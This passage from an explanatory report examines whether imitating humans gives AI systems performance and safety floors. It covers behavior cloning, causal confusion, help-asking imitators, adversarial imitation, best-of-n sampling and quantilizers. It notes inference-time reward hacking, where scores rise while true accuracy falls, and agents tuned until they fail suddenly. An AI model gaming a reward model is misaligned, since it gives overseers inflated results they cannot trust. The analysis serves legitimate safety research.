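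Spencer and colleagues speculate that the Goldilocks regime is common in practice, but the usual benchmarks are too easy to confirm this. With 25 demonstrations, plain behavior cloning came within the expert's margin of error in nearly all of seven standard control tasks. Good results on such benchmarks are weak evidence of how an imitator handles situations missing from its data.

### Stacking blocks too slowly

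Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes an imitator that can't do what its demonstrator does. A human stacks some blocks in about 3 seconds and succeeds 95% of the time; otherwise the pile collapses. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack them, but it can fail in a way that is almost indistinguishable from the human's failures.

Failure is the only outcome the human and the robot share, because the human's successes are all quick and the robot's are all slow. The table compares three policies for the robot, treating its failures as identical to the human's. The last column gives the chance that the human and the robot do the same thing in a pair of independent trials.

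| Robot's policy | Success rate | Total variation distance | Reverse KL | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fail | 0% | 0.95 | 3.0 nats | 5% |
| Succeed slowly 95% of the time, fail 5% | 95% | 0.95 | infinite | 0.25% |
| Always succeed slowly | 100% | 1 | infinite | 0% |

A policy that always fails has a reverse KL of ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats. A policy that ever succeeds slowly has an infinite reverse KL, because the human never does, so the worst policy is the closest match by this measure. Total variation distance is no better a guide, since it puts constant failure as close to the human as 95% slow success, and closer than 100% slow success.

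Fine-tuning minimizes forward KL, which is infinite for all three policies because the robot never succeeds quickly. Suppose it could do so one time in 10,000. The forward KL would then be 8.55 nats for a robot that otherwise always fails and 8.70 nats for one that fails 5% of the time and otherwise succeeds slowly, so the robot that almost always fails would still be the closer match.

The human's lead reaches the limit R·d here. With R = 1 and a distance of 0.95, the robot that always fails falls 0.95 short of the human. Imitation is an equally poor safety floor. If a collapsing pile could injure someone, the closest match to the human would raise the rate of such accidents from 5% to 100%, using only behavior that the human sometimes shows. Christiano concludes that imitation does not guarantee that an agent will avoid everything its user wouldn't do. He argues that this guarantee is also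 undesirable, because the robot's best option is something the human never does.

One reply is to choose a better measure of distance. Suppose that a quick success and a slow one are 0.1 apart, while any success and a failure are 1 apart. The smallest average change that turns the human's distribution into the robot's is then 0.95 for constant failure, 0.095 for slow success 95% of the time and 0.145 for constant slow success. This ranking is sensible, but somebody has to decide that speed matters less than success, and for written answers to open questions such distances could be as hard to specify as a score.

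Another reply is to change the demonstrations. If the human operates the robot by remote control, the demonstrations will show slow successes that the robot can reproduce. Christiano considers this setup and also suggests that the human could work with the help of another AI system. Remote control removes the physical differences between demonstrator and imitator, but not the limits on what the model can learn. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a follow-up essay, predicts that practical AI systems will be very powerful in some respects and below human level in others, so mismatches of this kind may persist. Christiano's fallback is to maximize a score, such as a rater's judgment of how well an action reproduces the intended behavior. He regards this as the only approach researchers really understand, but notes that maximization has its own problems.

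### When more information makes imitation worse

An imitator can also fail because demonstrations don't show which inputs led the demonstrator to act, a failure called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. It predicts the driver's actions well but drives badly, because the light is an effect of braking and not a cause. The same network trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on the road, and drives well. The network trained with the dashboard visible fails even though its images include everything relevant.

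A policy can have a low imitation loss and still drive badly. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver brakes once, for 50 frames in a row. A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong on only two frames, where braking starts and where it ends, so it is 99.8% accurate. But when it drives on its own from a moving start, it never brakes. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as widespread among imitators that see past observations.

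De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game. An imitator that was also given the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that was not, but it drove only about half as far (145 against 269). It averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though with a wide spread. In their own tests, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in simple control tasks and Atari games. Imitators with this input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did.

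Spencer and colleagues accept that such failures happen but dispute the causal explanation. Every relevant variable is visible in these tasks, so with unlimited data, full coverage of situations and a rich enough class of policies, behavior cloning would find the right policy. They attribute the failures to limited data or misspecification. They repeated some of the experiments with stronger optimization and different models, and report reasonable results.

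The two accounts fit different cases. In the braking example, the two frames on which the copycat policy fails are in the data, so a learner that fitted every frame would reject that policy. In the coffee example, no frame separates the cup from the bowl, and more recordings of the same kitchen would not help.

The remedies for the harder case use information from outside the recordings. De Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset either by asking the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions, or by running the resulting policies and comparing total rewards. In two control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to find the true causes. Asking the expert did not work in the Atari games, where agreement with the expert predicted reward poorly. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the human demonstrator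 was looking.

### Guesses that count as evidence

Sometimes the demonstrator knows something that the imitator cannot see. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a minimal example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. A model trained on records of the expert correctly learns that the expert chooses each box half the time and that the chosen box always contains the prize.

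The imitator has no information about where the prize is, so it opens a box at random, following the probabilities it learned. It then predicts with certainty that the box holds the prize, when the real chance is one half. The expert's choice of box was evidence about where the prize was, and the model wrongly treats its own choice as the same kind of evidence. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. In causal terms, the model conditions on its action as if it had observed someone else's, when it should treat the action as an intervention, which carries no information about its past causes.

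The example also shows that a perfect training loss doesn't guarantee that the imitator does as well as the expert. Given what the imitator can see, its probabilities match the expert's exactly at every step. Yet the expert finds the prize every time and the imitator only half the time, and the total variation distance between their distributions over whole runs is 0.5. The earlier proofs assume that the environment responds the same way whoever acts, so matching actions leads to matching runs. That assumption is false here given only the visible record, because opening box 1 reveals a prize more often when an informed expert opens it.

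No imitator could do better with the boxes, but self-delusion also causes avoidable failures. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. An imitator could discover the best machine by watching the payouts. But if it treats its own plays as the expert's, each play of a machine multiplies the odds that this machine is the best, against any other, by 6 (60% divided by 10%). A missing payout only divides those odds by 3, so they still double, and the imitator grows more confident in a machine that has just failed to pay. In two of three simulated runs of 20 plays, this imitator settled on a wrong machine. An imitator that used only the payouts as evidence had found the best machine by the end of all three runs.

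A language model is in a similar position when it writes. People who state a shop's opening hours usually know them, so a model that has guessed the hours may continue as if a well-informed person had written the guess. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the rest of the text reveals the missing information, and absurd dialogues when it doesn't. Training on the model's own output would reinforce the false inferences.

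More data does not solve the problem, even if the records contain every possible sequence of actions and results. Once the imitator does something the expert in a record did not do, that record no longer shows what should follow. Another record that starts with the imitator's action may come from a case where the hidden fact was different. Ortega and colleagues' solution resembles DAgger, with an expert who knows the hidden fact. Here the imitator needs the expert's answers even if it predicts the recorded actions perfectly.

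### Learning from the imitator's own runs

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study how such an imitator can recover. They call the tendency to repeat an early guess "latching". In their version of the slot-machine problem, the imitator gets noisy feedback on whether each choice was correct. Under some settings, an imitator trained only on recordings picks a machine at random and still plays it after 2,000 steps, so it is right in one run out of five.

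Small changes in the settings can turn success into complete failure. For the slot machines, a calculation shows that a false belief grows, on average, if the expert's choices are stronger evidence than the feedback, and fades if they are weaker. If an expert's choice multiplies the odds by 6, feedback that is right three times in four is too weak to correct the imitator, but feedback that is right more than six times in seven is strong enough. A less reliable expert can be safer to copy, because the imitator draws weaker conclusions from its own actions. Swamy and colleagues saw this effect in their simulations.

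The remedy is on-policy training, in which the imitator learns from its own runs. It can ask an expert questions, or practice in an environment until chosen averages of its behavior match the expert's (moment matching). Swamy and colleagues prove that the average shortfall per step then depends only on the errors that remain late in a long run. For training on recordings alone, their upper bound adds up the errors from the whole run, and in some problems the shortfall is that large. The on-policy guarantee requires that the hidden fact stay fixed during the run, that observations eventually reveal it, and that early mistakes be recoverable.

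They tested this on simulated running robots that had to reach a target speed known only to the expert. Giving behavior cloning the last five steps of history made its average performance worse. DAgger had no such sharp decline, and given enough time, it predicted the expert's actions better with the history than without it.

These results give a performance floor for long tasks, but only a weak safety floor. A long-run average doesn't reflect what happens while the imitator is still learning what the expert knew. If one early guess can do permanent damage, the assumption that the imitator can recover fails.

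### An imitator that asks for help

An imitator could instead hand a decision back to the demonstrator when the demonstrations leave it open. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) analyzes such a design. Earlier theory assumed that the task restarts after each run, so mistakes in one run don't carry over to the next. The paper's proofs cover a single run that never restarts, with a demonstrator who stays available throughout.

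The imitator keeps a weight for every candidate model of the demonstrator. It updates the weights only on actions that the demonstrator chose, so its own guesses never count as evidence about the demonstrator. At each step it does the following:

1. It keeps every model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all the likelier ones.
2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these top models gives.
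3. It acts with these lowest probabilities. They add up to less than 1 if the models disagree, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose one top model gives two actions probabilities of 90% and 10%, and another gives them 60% and 40%. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, 60% for the first and 10% for the second, and asks with the remaining 30%. In the missing backup example, policy A asks first and policy B deletes. If both policies are among the top models, the lowest probability for each action is zero, so the imitator is certain to ask.

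The safety argument depends on the true model staying among the top ones. It stays there forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's starting weight. While it does, the imitator acting by itself is never more likely to take an action than the demonstrator would be. Asking for help can raise an action's total probability, because the demonstrator may choose it too, but if the imitator asks with probability q, the total is at most (1 + q) times the demonstrator's own probability. An action the demonstrator would never take therefore has probability zero.

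For events that are merely unlikely, the main theorem limits the probability that they happen under the imitator. It assumes that the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Let p be the probability of a bad event within t steps if the demonstrator acts throughout. Let s be A(24/w + 12)/α³, where A is the number of available actions. While the true model stays among the top ones, the event's probability under the imitator is at most

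t²s / [ln(t²s/27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²s/p)^(1/3)/3)]³.

This limit goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. In a favorable case with two actions, w = 0.5 and α = 0.005, the true model stays in the top set with probability at least 99%. Even then, for a run of 100 steps, the limit falls below 1 only if p is below about 10⁻⁹²³⁰. Over so short a run, a cruder argument does better. Each step at most doubles the probability, which gives a useful limit once p is below about 10⁻³⁰. Neither limit helps with a harm that humans commit once in 10,000 tries. The guarantee therefore provides a strong floor for acts that demonstrators never commit, but almost none for acts they commit rarely.

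The frequency of questions also has a proven limit. The expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities, over all time, is at most s. This allows endless questions as long as they become rarer fast enough. For example, asking with probability 1/√t at step t would keep the sum finite and lead to about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

In a simulation, the imitator asked for help far less often than the theory allows. It took over part of the work of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and it had about half a million models of the agent to choose from. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, or in roughly 4% of the steps on which a client wanted a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs. With equal starting weights, s in this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

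The imitator is not computable in its most general form, where the candidate models are all possible programs. Finding the top candidates would mean running every program, and no procedure can determine in general which programs will finish. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda point out that restricting the candidates to programs that run in linear time makes the imitator computable. It would still have to compare an impractically large number of programs. In a later paper that proposes using this imitator to restrain a reward-seeking system, Cohen and colleagues call the imitator intractable and leave a practical approximation as an open question. A small ensemble of networks might be a first step, but they hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible, because it could miss a plausible model of the demonstrator.

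The proofs also require one of the candidates to match the demonstrator exactly, which is unlikely when the demonstrator is human. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) relaxes this requirement for a related kind of imitator, which can stop when the environment changes after training. Its guarantee weakens gradually as the best available policy becomes more likely to depart from the expert at some point in a run. The theory for the help-asking imitator also assumes that the demonstrator's choices depend only on a record that the imitator can see, so it does not cover an expert who privately knows which box holds the prize.

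## Proofs about adversarial imitation

Adversarial imitation compares behavior over whole runs, while behavior cloning compares actions only in recorded situations. The imitator performs the task, and a second model, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the imitator's behavior from the demonstrators'. The imitator then learns to act in ways that the discriminator classifies as human. The guarantee depends on which differences the discriminator can detect.

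### Matching the averages of known features

Abbeel and Ng (2004) presented an early version of the game in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their example is highway driving, where the reward is hard to write down but the features that affect it, such as collisions and lane choice, are fairly easy to list. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. The expected reward is then the same weighted sum of the features' averages, so an imitator that matches the demonstrator's averages earns the same expected reward, whatever the weights are.

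The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with any policy and measure its feature averages.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin. This is the discriminator's move.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, measure its averages and return to step 2.

At the end, some mixture of these policies has feature averages within ε of the demonstrator's. To follow the mixture, the imitator picks one policy at random at the start of each run. If the weights' absolute values add up to at most 1, the mixture's expected reward is at most ε below or above the demonstrator's.

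The number of demonstrations in the proof depends on the number of features, not the number of possible situations. With 15 features, about 77,000 demonstrations are enough to come within 5% of the largest possible total reward, with 95% confidence. Abbeel and Ng needed far fewer in a driving simulator, where two minutes of driving was enough to copy the general character of each of five styles, including a "nasty" one in which the driver tried to hit other cars. The nasty driver was in collision about 11.7% of the time and its imitator about 13.3%. A careful driver had no collisions in the two minutes, and its imitator was in collision about 0.01% of the time. The method copied both reckless and careful driving, and a close match on average still allowed a small rate of collisions that were absent from the careful driver's recording.

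### A neural network as the discriminator

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, replaced the weighted list of features with a neural network that takes in a situation and an action. They adapted the idea from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, who had trained one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. For imitation, each round has three steps:

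1. The imitator performs the task several times.
2. The discriminator trains on steps from these runs and from the demonstrations. For each step, it estimates the probability D that the step came from the demonstrator. (Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels.)
3. Reinforcement learning changes the imitator's policy slightly, using −ln(1 − D) as the reward.

Suppose a certain action in a certain situation makes up a share h of the demonstrator's steps and a share m of the imitator's. With equal numbers of steps from both, the best estimate maximizes h ln D + m ln(1 − D). Setting the derivative h/D − m/(1 − D) to zero gives

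D = h/(h + m).

If an action makes up 3% of the demonstrator's behavior and 1% of the imitator's, D is 0.75 and the reward is 1.39. If the shares are equal, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69. The imitator therefore gets more reward for actions it takes less often than the demonstrator does. This reward falls as the imitator catches up, whereas a fixed reward would keep favoring the same action. At a perfect match, D is 0.5 everywhere and the discriminator does no better than chance.

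With an ideal discriminator, the game minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of shares. This is the average of two KL divergences, one from each distribution to the midpoint between them. It is zero only if the distributions are the same, in which case the imitator follows the demonstrator's policy in every situation it reaches. The shares also reflect the consequences of earlier mistakes, because an imitator that drives into a ditch and stays there spends many steps in a situation the demonstrator rarely or never meets.

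Even an ideal discriminator can strongly discourage a rare harm while its overall accuracy stays close to chance. Suppose a harmful act makes up 0.01% of human steps and 2% of the imitator's. D is then about 0.5% for that act and the reward is 0.005, which puts strong pressure on the imitator to stop. But on steps drawn equally from both, the discriminator would identify the source correctly only about 51% of the time. A developer who saw that figure might conclude that the match was nearly perfect.

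Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrators trained by reinforcement learning. On the harder tasks, it nearly always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. For a simulated humanoid, it matched the demonstrator with every amount of data tested, while behavior cloning never got above 60% of the demonstrator's performance. On a simple reaching task, behavior cloning needed fewer demonstrations than the adversarial method. For a four-legged robot, two methods that matched fixed lists of features did worse than choosing actions at random, which shows that performance can depend heavily on which features are listed. The adversarial method generally needed few demonstrations, but it took about as many practice steps as reinforcement learning had needed to train the demonstrators from the true reward.

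### Three kinds of moments

A moment is the average of some function of situations and actions. In *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), the discriminator picks the function whose average differs most between imitator and demonstrator, and the imitator is trained to reduce that difference. The function can be a possible reward for a single step or an action value, which is the expected total reward from that step onwards if the agent takes a given action.

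Let ε be the largest difference that remains, averaged over the steps and measured relative to the range of the functions. As before, H is the number of steps and u the largest cost of one error from which the demonstrator then recovers. (Swamy and colleagues write T for the horizon and H for the recovery cost.) Leaving out constants, their bounds are:

| What the discriminator compares | Access needed besides demonstrations | Largest loss | Example |
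|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards over whole runs | An environment to practice in | εH | Generative adversarial imitation |
| Action values in recorded situations | None | εH² | Behavior cloning |
| Action values in the imitator's own situations | An environment to practice in and a demonstrator who answers questions | εuH | DAgger |

An action value can be as large as H, so a relative error of ε can reduce the expected reward by εH per step and by εH² over the task. If the demonstrator can recover quickly, the values of different actions differ by at most u, and the possible loss over the task falls to εuH.

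A task with a cliff shows why the access matters. The demonstrator never steps off, and an agent that falls stays at the bottom for the rest of the task. Suppose the task has 1,000 steps and ε is 0.0001. A discriminator that compares whole runs counts every step the imitator spends at the bottom, so this ε allows a fall at the first step in only 0.01% of runs, an average loss of 0.1 steps per run. The recordings never show the bottom, so a discriminator that compares actions only in recorded situations counts just the one wrong action, averaged over 1,000 steps. The same ε then allows a fall at the first step in 10% of runs, an average loss of 100 steps per run.

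Examples of this kind prove that the first two bounds are tight up to constants for every algorithm of their type. Like Ross and Bagnell's bound, these two bounds take the error as given, so they don't conflict with the horizon-free result of Foster and colleagues.

Irreversible mistakes are still harmful when whole runs are compared. Swamy and colleagues show that if the demonstrator cannot recover from a mistake, keeping ε small can require an error rate that shrinks as the task gets longer.

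Matching rewards can also require a much harder search than matching action values. If each step offers two actions and every sequence of actions leads somewhere different, a 20-step task has 1,048,576 possible runs. Matching rewards may mean searching among all of them, while matching action values means choosing between two actions at each step, for a total of 40 options.

The choice of functions also matters in practice. In one of the paper's simulations, an expert pilots a drone through a forest, dodging trees sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. An imitator that matches the expert's average action flies straight into the tree, and corrections from the expert don't help, because their average also points at the tree. The imitator gets through when the functions make a coarser comparison, measuring only whether the drone swerves, regardless of direction.

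### Why matching is both a floor and a ceiling

When the game over whole runs ends, every function f that the discriminator can use satisfies

imitator's average of f − demonstrators' average of f ≤ ε.

Let r be the true reward per step. If the discriminator can use r, the imitator's average reward is at most ε above the demonstrators', which is a ceiling. If it can use −r, the imitator's average reward is at most ε below theirs, which is a floor. Swamy and colleagues assume that the discriminator's set of functions is closed under negation, meaning that it contains the negative of every function in it. Such a set gives both bounds or neither. Abbeel and Ng's weights have the same property because they can be positive or negative. With such a set, the discriminator penalizes an imitator for crashing less often than the demonstrators, just as it does for crashing more often.

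The argument doesn't cover quantities that the discriminator cannot express. If a list of driving features covers lanes and nearby cars but not pedestrians, an imitator can match the demonstrator's average on every feature and still hit pedestrians more often, or less often, than the demonstrator. If the features capture only part of the reward, Abbeel and Ng's floor weakens in proportion to the largest amount they miss in any state.

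A neural network discriminator has no explicit list of features, but it can also detect only some differences. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) shows why this limit is necessary. With a finite number of examples, an unrestricted discriminator can memorize the human data and reject everything else, so the measured Jensen–Shannon divergence can be at its maximum even for a perfect imitator. If the discriminator has p parameters, the measured difference is reliable once the number of examples grows slightly faster than p. But this measure includes only differences that the discriminator can detect, so it can be close to zero even when the human and imitator distributions are far apart.

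Their theorem implies that a generator that only replays a large enough fixed sample of real data will pass the test. An imitator that did this would lack every human precaution too rare to appear in the sample. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes more generally that a small difference may mean either that the distributions are close or that the discriminator is too weak to separate them.

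### A one-sided game

Matching the demonstrator is no longer a ceiling if people know whether more or less of each feature is better. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, object that matching makes an imitator do almost as well as the demonstrator but "also almost as badly". They define every feature so that more of it is better, and assume that the true reward is a mix of these features with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. An opponent chooses the weights that minimize the imitator's lead over the demonstrator, and the imitator maximizes its lead under those weights. The opponent always puts all the weight on the feature where the lead is smallest, so the imitator maximizes its smallest lead on any feature.

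This lead, called the value of the game, is never negative. For any fixed weights, the best policy for those weights is at least as good as the demonstrator. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees that there is a single mixture of policies at least as good as the demonstrator for all permitted weights.

Suppose a human averages 0.60 on one feature and 0.90 on another, and a different policy averages 0.70 and 0.95. Matching rejects this policy, because its averages differ from the human's by 0.10 and 0.05. The one-sided game accepts it. If w is the unknown weight on the first feature, its lead is

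0.10w + 0.05(1 − w) ≥ 0.05,

so it gains at least 0.05 whatever w is. A policy that averages 0.80 and 0.88 would beat the human whenever w is above 1/11, but it has no guaranteed gain, because the second feature might carry all the weight.

Adding the negative of each feature restores the ceiling. The opponent can then put all the weight on the negative of the first feature, where the policy with feature averages of 0.70 and 0.95 scores 0.10 below the human. The value of the game falls to zero, and the imitator copies the human. Syed and Schapire recommend adding a feature's negative whenever people are unsure whether more of that feature is good or bad.

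The guaranteed gain covers only features on the list. Suppose the human causes some unlisted harm in 0.01% of runs and the better-scoring policy causes it in 5.01%. The extra harm cancels the guaranteed gain of 0.05 if each occurrence subtracts one point on the same scale, and it makes the policy far worse than the human if each subtracts 100. Matching doesn't protect against unlisted harms either, but the one-sided game searches for gains beyond what humans achieve, and some of these gains may depend on the unlisted harm.

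Syed and Schapire compared both methods in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. A deliberately bad driver went slowly, hit cars 2.23 times per second and left the road 8 times per second. The imitator trained by matching did exactly the same. The one-sided imitator drove at medium speed without hitting cars or leaving the road. A version of the one-sided method that used no demonstrations had the same results, so the improvement came from the features.

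The demonstrator drove fast, ignored collisions, and had 1.1 of them per second. The one-sided imitator drove just as fast and had 0.5 per second. The version without demonstrations drove at medium speed and had none. The imitator was less safe than that version, probably because the demonstrations set a floor on every feature, including speed.

### Beating every demonstration

Syed and Schapire's imitator only has to beat the demonstrators' average. In *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) pursue the more ambitious aim of doing at least as well as every demonstration on every feature. Such a policy would be no worse than any demonstrator by that demonstrator's own standards, even if different people weigh the features differently.

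This is often impossible. If one person finishes in 4 seconds with 1 error and another in 2 seconds with 3 errors, a policy has to finish in 2 seconds with 1 error to equal or beat both on every feature. Conference slides by Ziebart and colleagues point out that the set of policies that beat everyone shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, and can become empty. The method therefore minimizes "subdominance", a measure of how far a policy is from beating a demonstration by a chosen margin. For a single cost, where lower is better, it is

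max(0, α × (imitator's cost − demonstration's cost) + 1),

where training sets the sensitivity α. With α = 1 and an imitator's cost of 4, a demonstration with a cost of 3 adds 2 to the loss, and one with a cost of 9 adds nothing. A demonstration with a cost of 90 would also add nothing, so very bad demonstrations do not drag the imitator down as they would drag down an average.

The guarantee is that, averaged over possible training sets, the share of new demonstrations that the policy equals or beats on every feature is at least the share of training demonstrations that it beats by more than the margin. For example, if the policy beats 80 of 100 training demonstrations by more than the margin, it should equal or beat at least 80% of new demonstrations from the same population.

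Ziebart and colleagues tested this on recordings of 20 people moving a computer cursor to a target. The policy equaled or beat 78% of new demonstrations on all six cost features, which measured distance from the target, speed and acceleration in two directions. An older method, which treats demonstrations as noisy attempts at optimal behavior, did so for 50%, or 72% after the researchers removed slow demonstrations from its training data. The features were given in advance, so "superhuman" means better on those six measures. For harm, the method has the same gap as the one-sided game. A follow-up, *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025), aims for behavior that the demonstrator would find acceptable, but it also relies on an assumed class of cost functions.

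### A human who makes the task easy to copy

All these games can go wrong if the imitator lacks some of the demonstrator's abilities, as in the block-stacking case. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, another essay by Christiano, describes a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star that the machine cannot learn to collect. The discriminator may learn to classify any player who collects a star as human. A machine trained to fool it may then keep trying to collect stars and score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score another way.

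In *Mimicry and meeting halfway* on Arbital, Christiano proposes that the human should adapt too. The human always completes the task, but in the way that looks most like the machine's behavior. The machine tries to look like the human, and the discriminator tries to tell them apart. In the video game, the human would stop collecting stars. The discriminator would then need another way to tell the players apart, and this would continue until one side could make no further progress.

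Christiano describes the reach of this method as the "intersection" of the human's and the machine's abilities. A task is in the intersection if each can do it in a way that the discriminator can't distinguish from the other's. He supposes that the machine still fails at a task after training has settled down. The human always succeeds, and by assumption the discriminator can recognize success, so it can tell the two apart. Its rule classifies every successful way of doing the task as "human" or "machine". The machine can't find a successful way that is classified as human, or it would use it, and the human can't find one classified as machine for the same reason. They therefore can't both succeed in ways that the discriminator can't distinguish, so the task is outside the intersection.

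The intersection of the human's and the machine's abilities can be weaker than either's abilities alone. If the human can only walk and the machine can only crawl, both can move, but they share no way of moving. The method therefore has a performance floor only on tasks within the intersection, and its ceiling may be below what the machine could do by other means. The human also has to understand the discriminator's rule well enough to work around it, which is easy with a short list of weights but may require explanations or much trial and error with a neural network.

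The argument for safety is that neither the machine nor the discriminator is rewarded for results in the world. Only the human chooses how to reach the goal, and a human is very unlikely to choose something catastrophic. A discriminator that recognizes catastrophic consequences would also treat them as a sign of the machine, so the machine would have a reason to avoid them. The discriminator gives no such protection against harms it doesn't recognize. The human's choices could also become less safe, because the human is under pressure to drop habits the machine can't copy. If an employee phones a colleague before deleting files and the machine can't make calls, the phone call identifies the human. The employee would have to give up this precaution unless the task definition requires it.

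Christiano expects the human to work with AI assistants, which could raise the ceiling well above unaided human ability. Each improved machine could then help with the demonstrations for the next one. He is unsure how often this would work.

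## Proofs about optimizing a reward while staying close to human behavior

Developers usually want a model to do better than the people it copies. They can start from an imitator and use a reward to improve it, while limiting how far it moves from human behavior. They hope performance will rise above the human level while harm stays near it. Whether human behavior then acts as a floor depends on what the limit measures. A cap on how much more likely any single response can become protects against rare harm far better than a cap on the average divergence from human behavior.

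### Picking the best of n responses

In best-of-n sampling, an imitator writes n responses, and the one a reward model scores highest is used. That response can be harmful only if at least one of the n is, so the probability of harm is at most n times the imitator's. For example, an imitator might cause a particular kind of harm once in 10,000 responses, the same rate as its demonstrators. If n is 16, the rate rises to at most 16 in 10,000, even if harmful responses always get the highest scores. If the scores are unrelated to the harm, the rate stays at 1 in 10,000.

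Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probabilities. Let m(y) be the imitator's probability of response y, F(y) the probability that one of its responses scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have the same score, best-of-n returns y with probability

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ ≤ n · m(y).

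The inequality holds because F(y) and F⁻(y) differ by m(y) and neither exceeds 1.

Performance can improve a lot under this cap. If humans solve a problem 10% of the time and the reward model scores correct solutions above incorrect ones, best-of-16 sampling solves it 81% of the time.

Beirami and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the imitator is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 nats for n = 16. A limit on the KL alone would guarantee much less. Another policy within 1.84 nats of the imitator could commit the same harm 26% of the time, because KL is an average and all of the divergence can come from making one act more likely.

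The factor n multiplies the imitator's rate of harm, which may be higher than the human rate. An imitator within a total variation distance of 0.02 of its demonstrators might cause the harm 2% of the time, and best-of-16 sampling could raise that to about 28%.

### When the reward model is wrong

The cap also gives a performance floor, which falls as n grows. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the imitator's responses. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, so the mean squared error on the selected responses is at most nε², and their average error is at most √n · ε. Selection never lowers the reward model's average score, so the average true reward falls by at most (1 + √n)ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.10 for n = 16. For n = 2,500 the bound is 1.02, which guarantees nothing because the loss cannot exceed 1.

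Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that in some tasks the loss does reach about √n · ε, measured against a better policy whose responses the imitator could plausibly produce. In their experiments on school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose with n and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the true reward can instead rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

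Huang and colleagues propose a method that avoids this problem. It multiplies each response's probability by (score − λ)/β, or by zero if the score is below λ. Here β sets the strength of the limit, and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The result is the best policy under a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative change in probability. If scores range from 0 to R, no response becomes more than 1 + R/β times as likely. Drawing more samples makes the result more accurate without weakening this limit.

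### Quantilizers

*New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor had proposed earlier. A quantilizer ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the best fraction q of a base distribution, for example actions weighted by how likely a human is to take them. With q = 0.1, it samples from the best tenth.

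Every action in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely, and all others become impossible. So the expected value of any non-negative cost is at most 1/q times its expected value under the base distribution, even if the operator doesn't know what the cost is. MIRI gives the example of an agent without this limit that trades on the stock market to make money, regardless of whether it causes a crash. If one human trading plan in 10,000 would cause a crash, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses such a plan at most 10 times in 10,000.

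Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on costs achieves higher expected utility. Suppose again that humans succeed 10% of the time and the utility function ranks successes highest. A 0.1-quantilizer always succeeds, while best-of-10, which has the same tenfold limit on costs, succeeds 65% of the time.

This safety floor is only as good as the base distribution, because a tenfold increase in a harm is acceptable only if humans rarely cause it. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the related assumption that people may forget to include some failures in a reward function, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. It concludes that quantilizing is best when some fairly common actions are much better than the average human action, and that plain imitation is best otherwise. Quantilizing changes little if a human would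 almost certainly take one particular action, because the best tenth of the distribution then consists mostly of that action.

Choosing q is also hard. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, warns that an operator can keep adjusting q to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Suppose the highest-scoring plans are all harmful and make up one human plan in 10,000. The system then picks a harmful plan 0.1% of the time at q = 0.1, 1% at q = 0.01 and 100% at q = 0.0001, while the measured utility rises with each reduction in q.

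### Choosing again at every step

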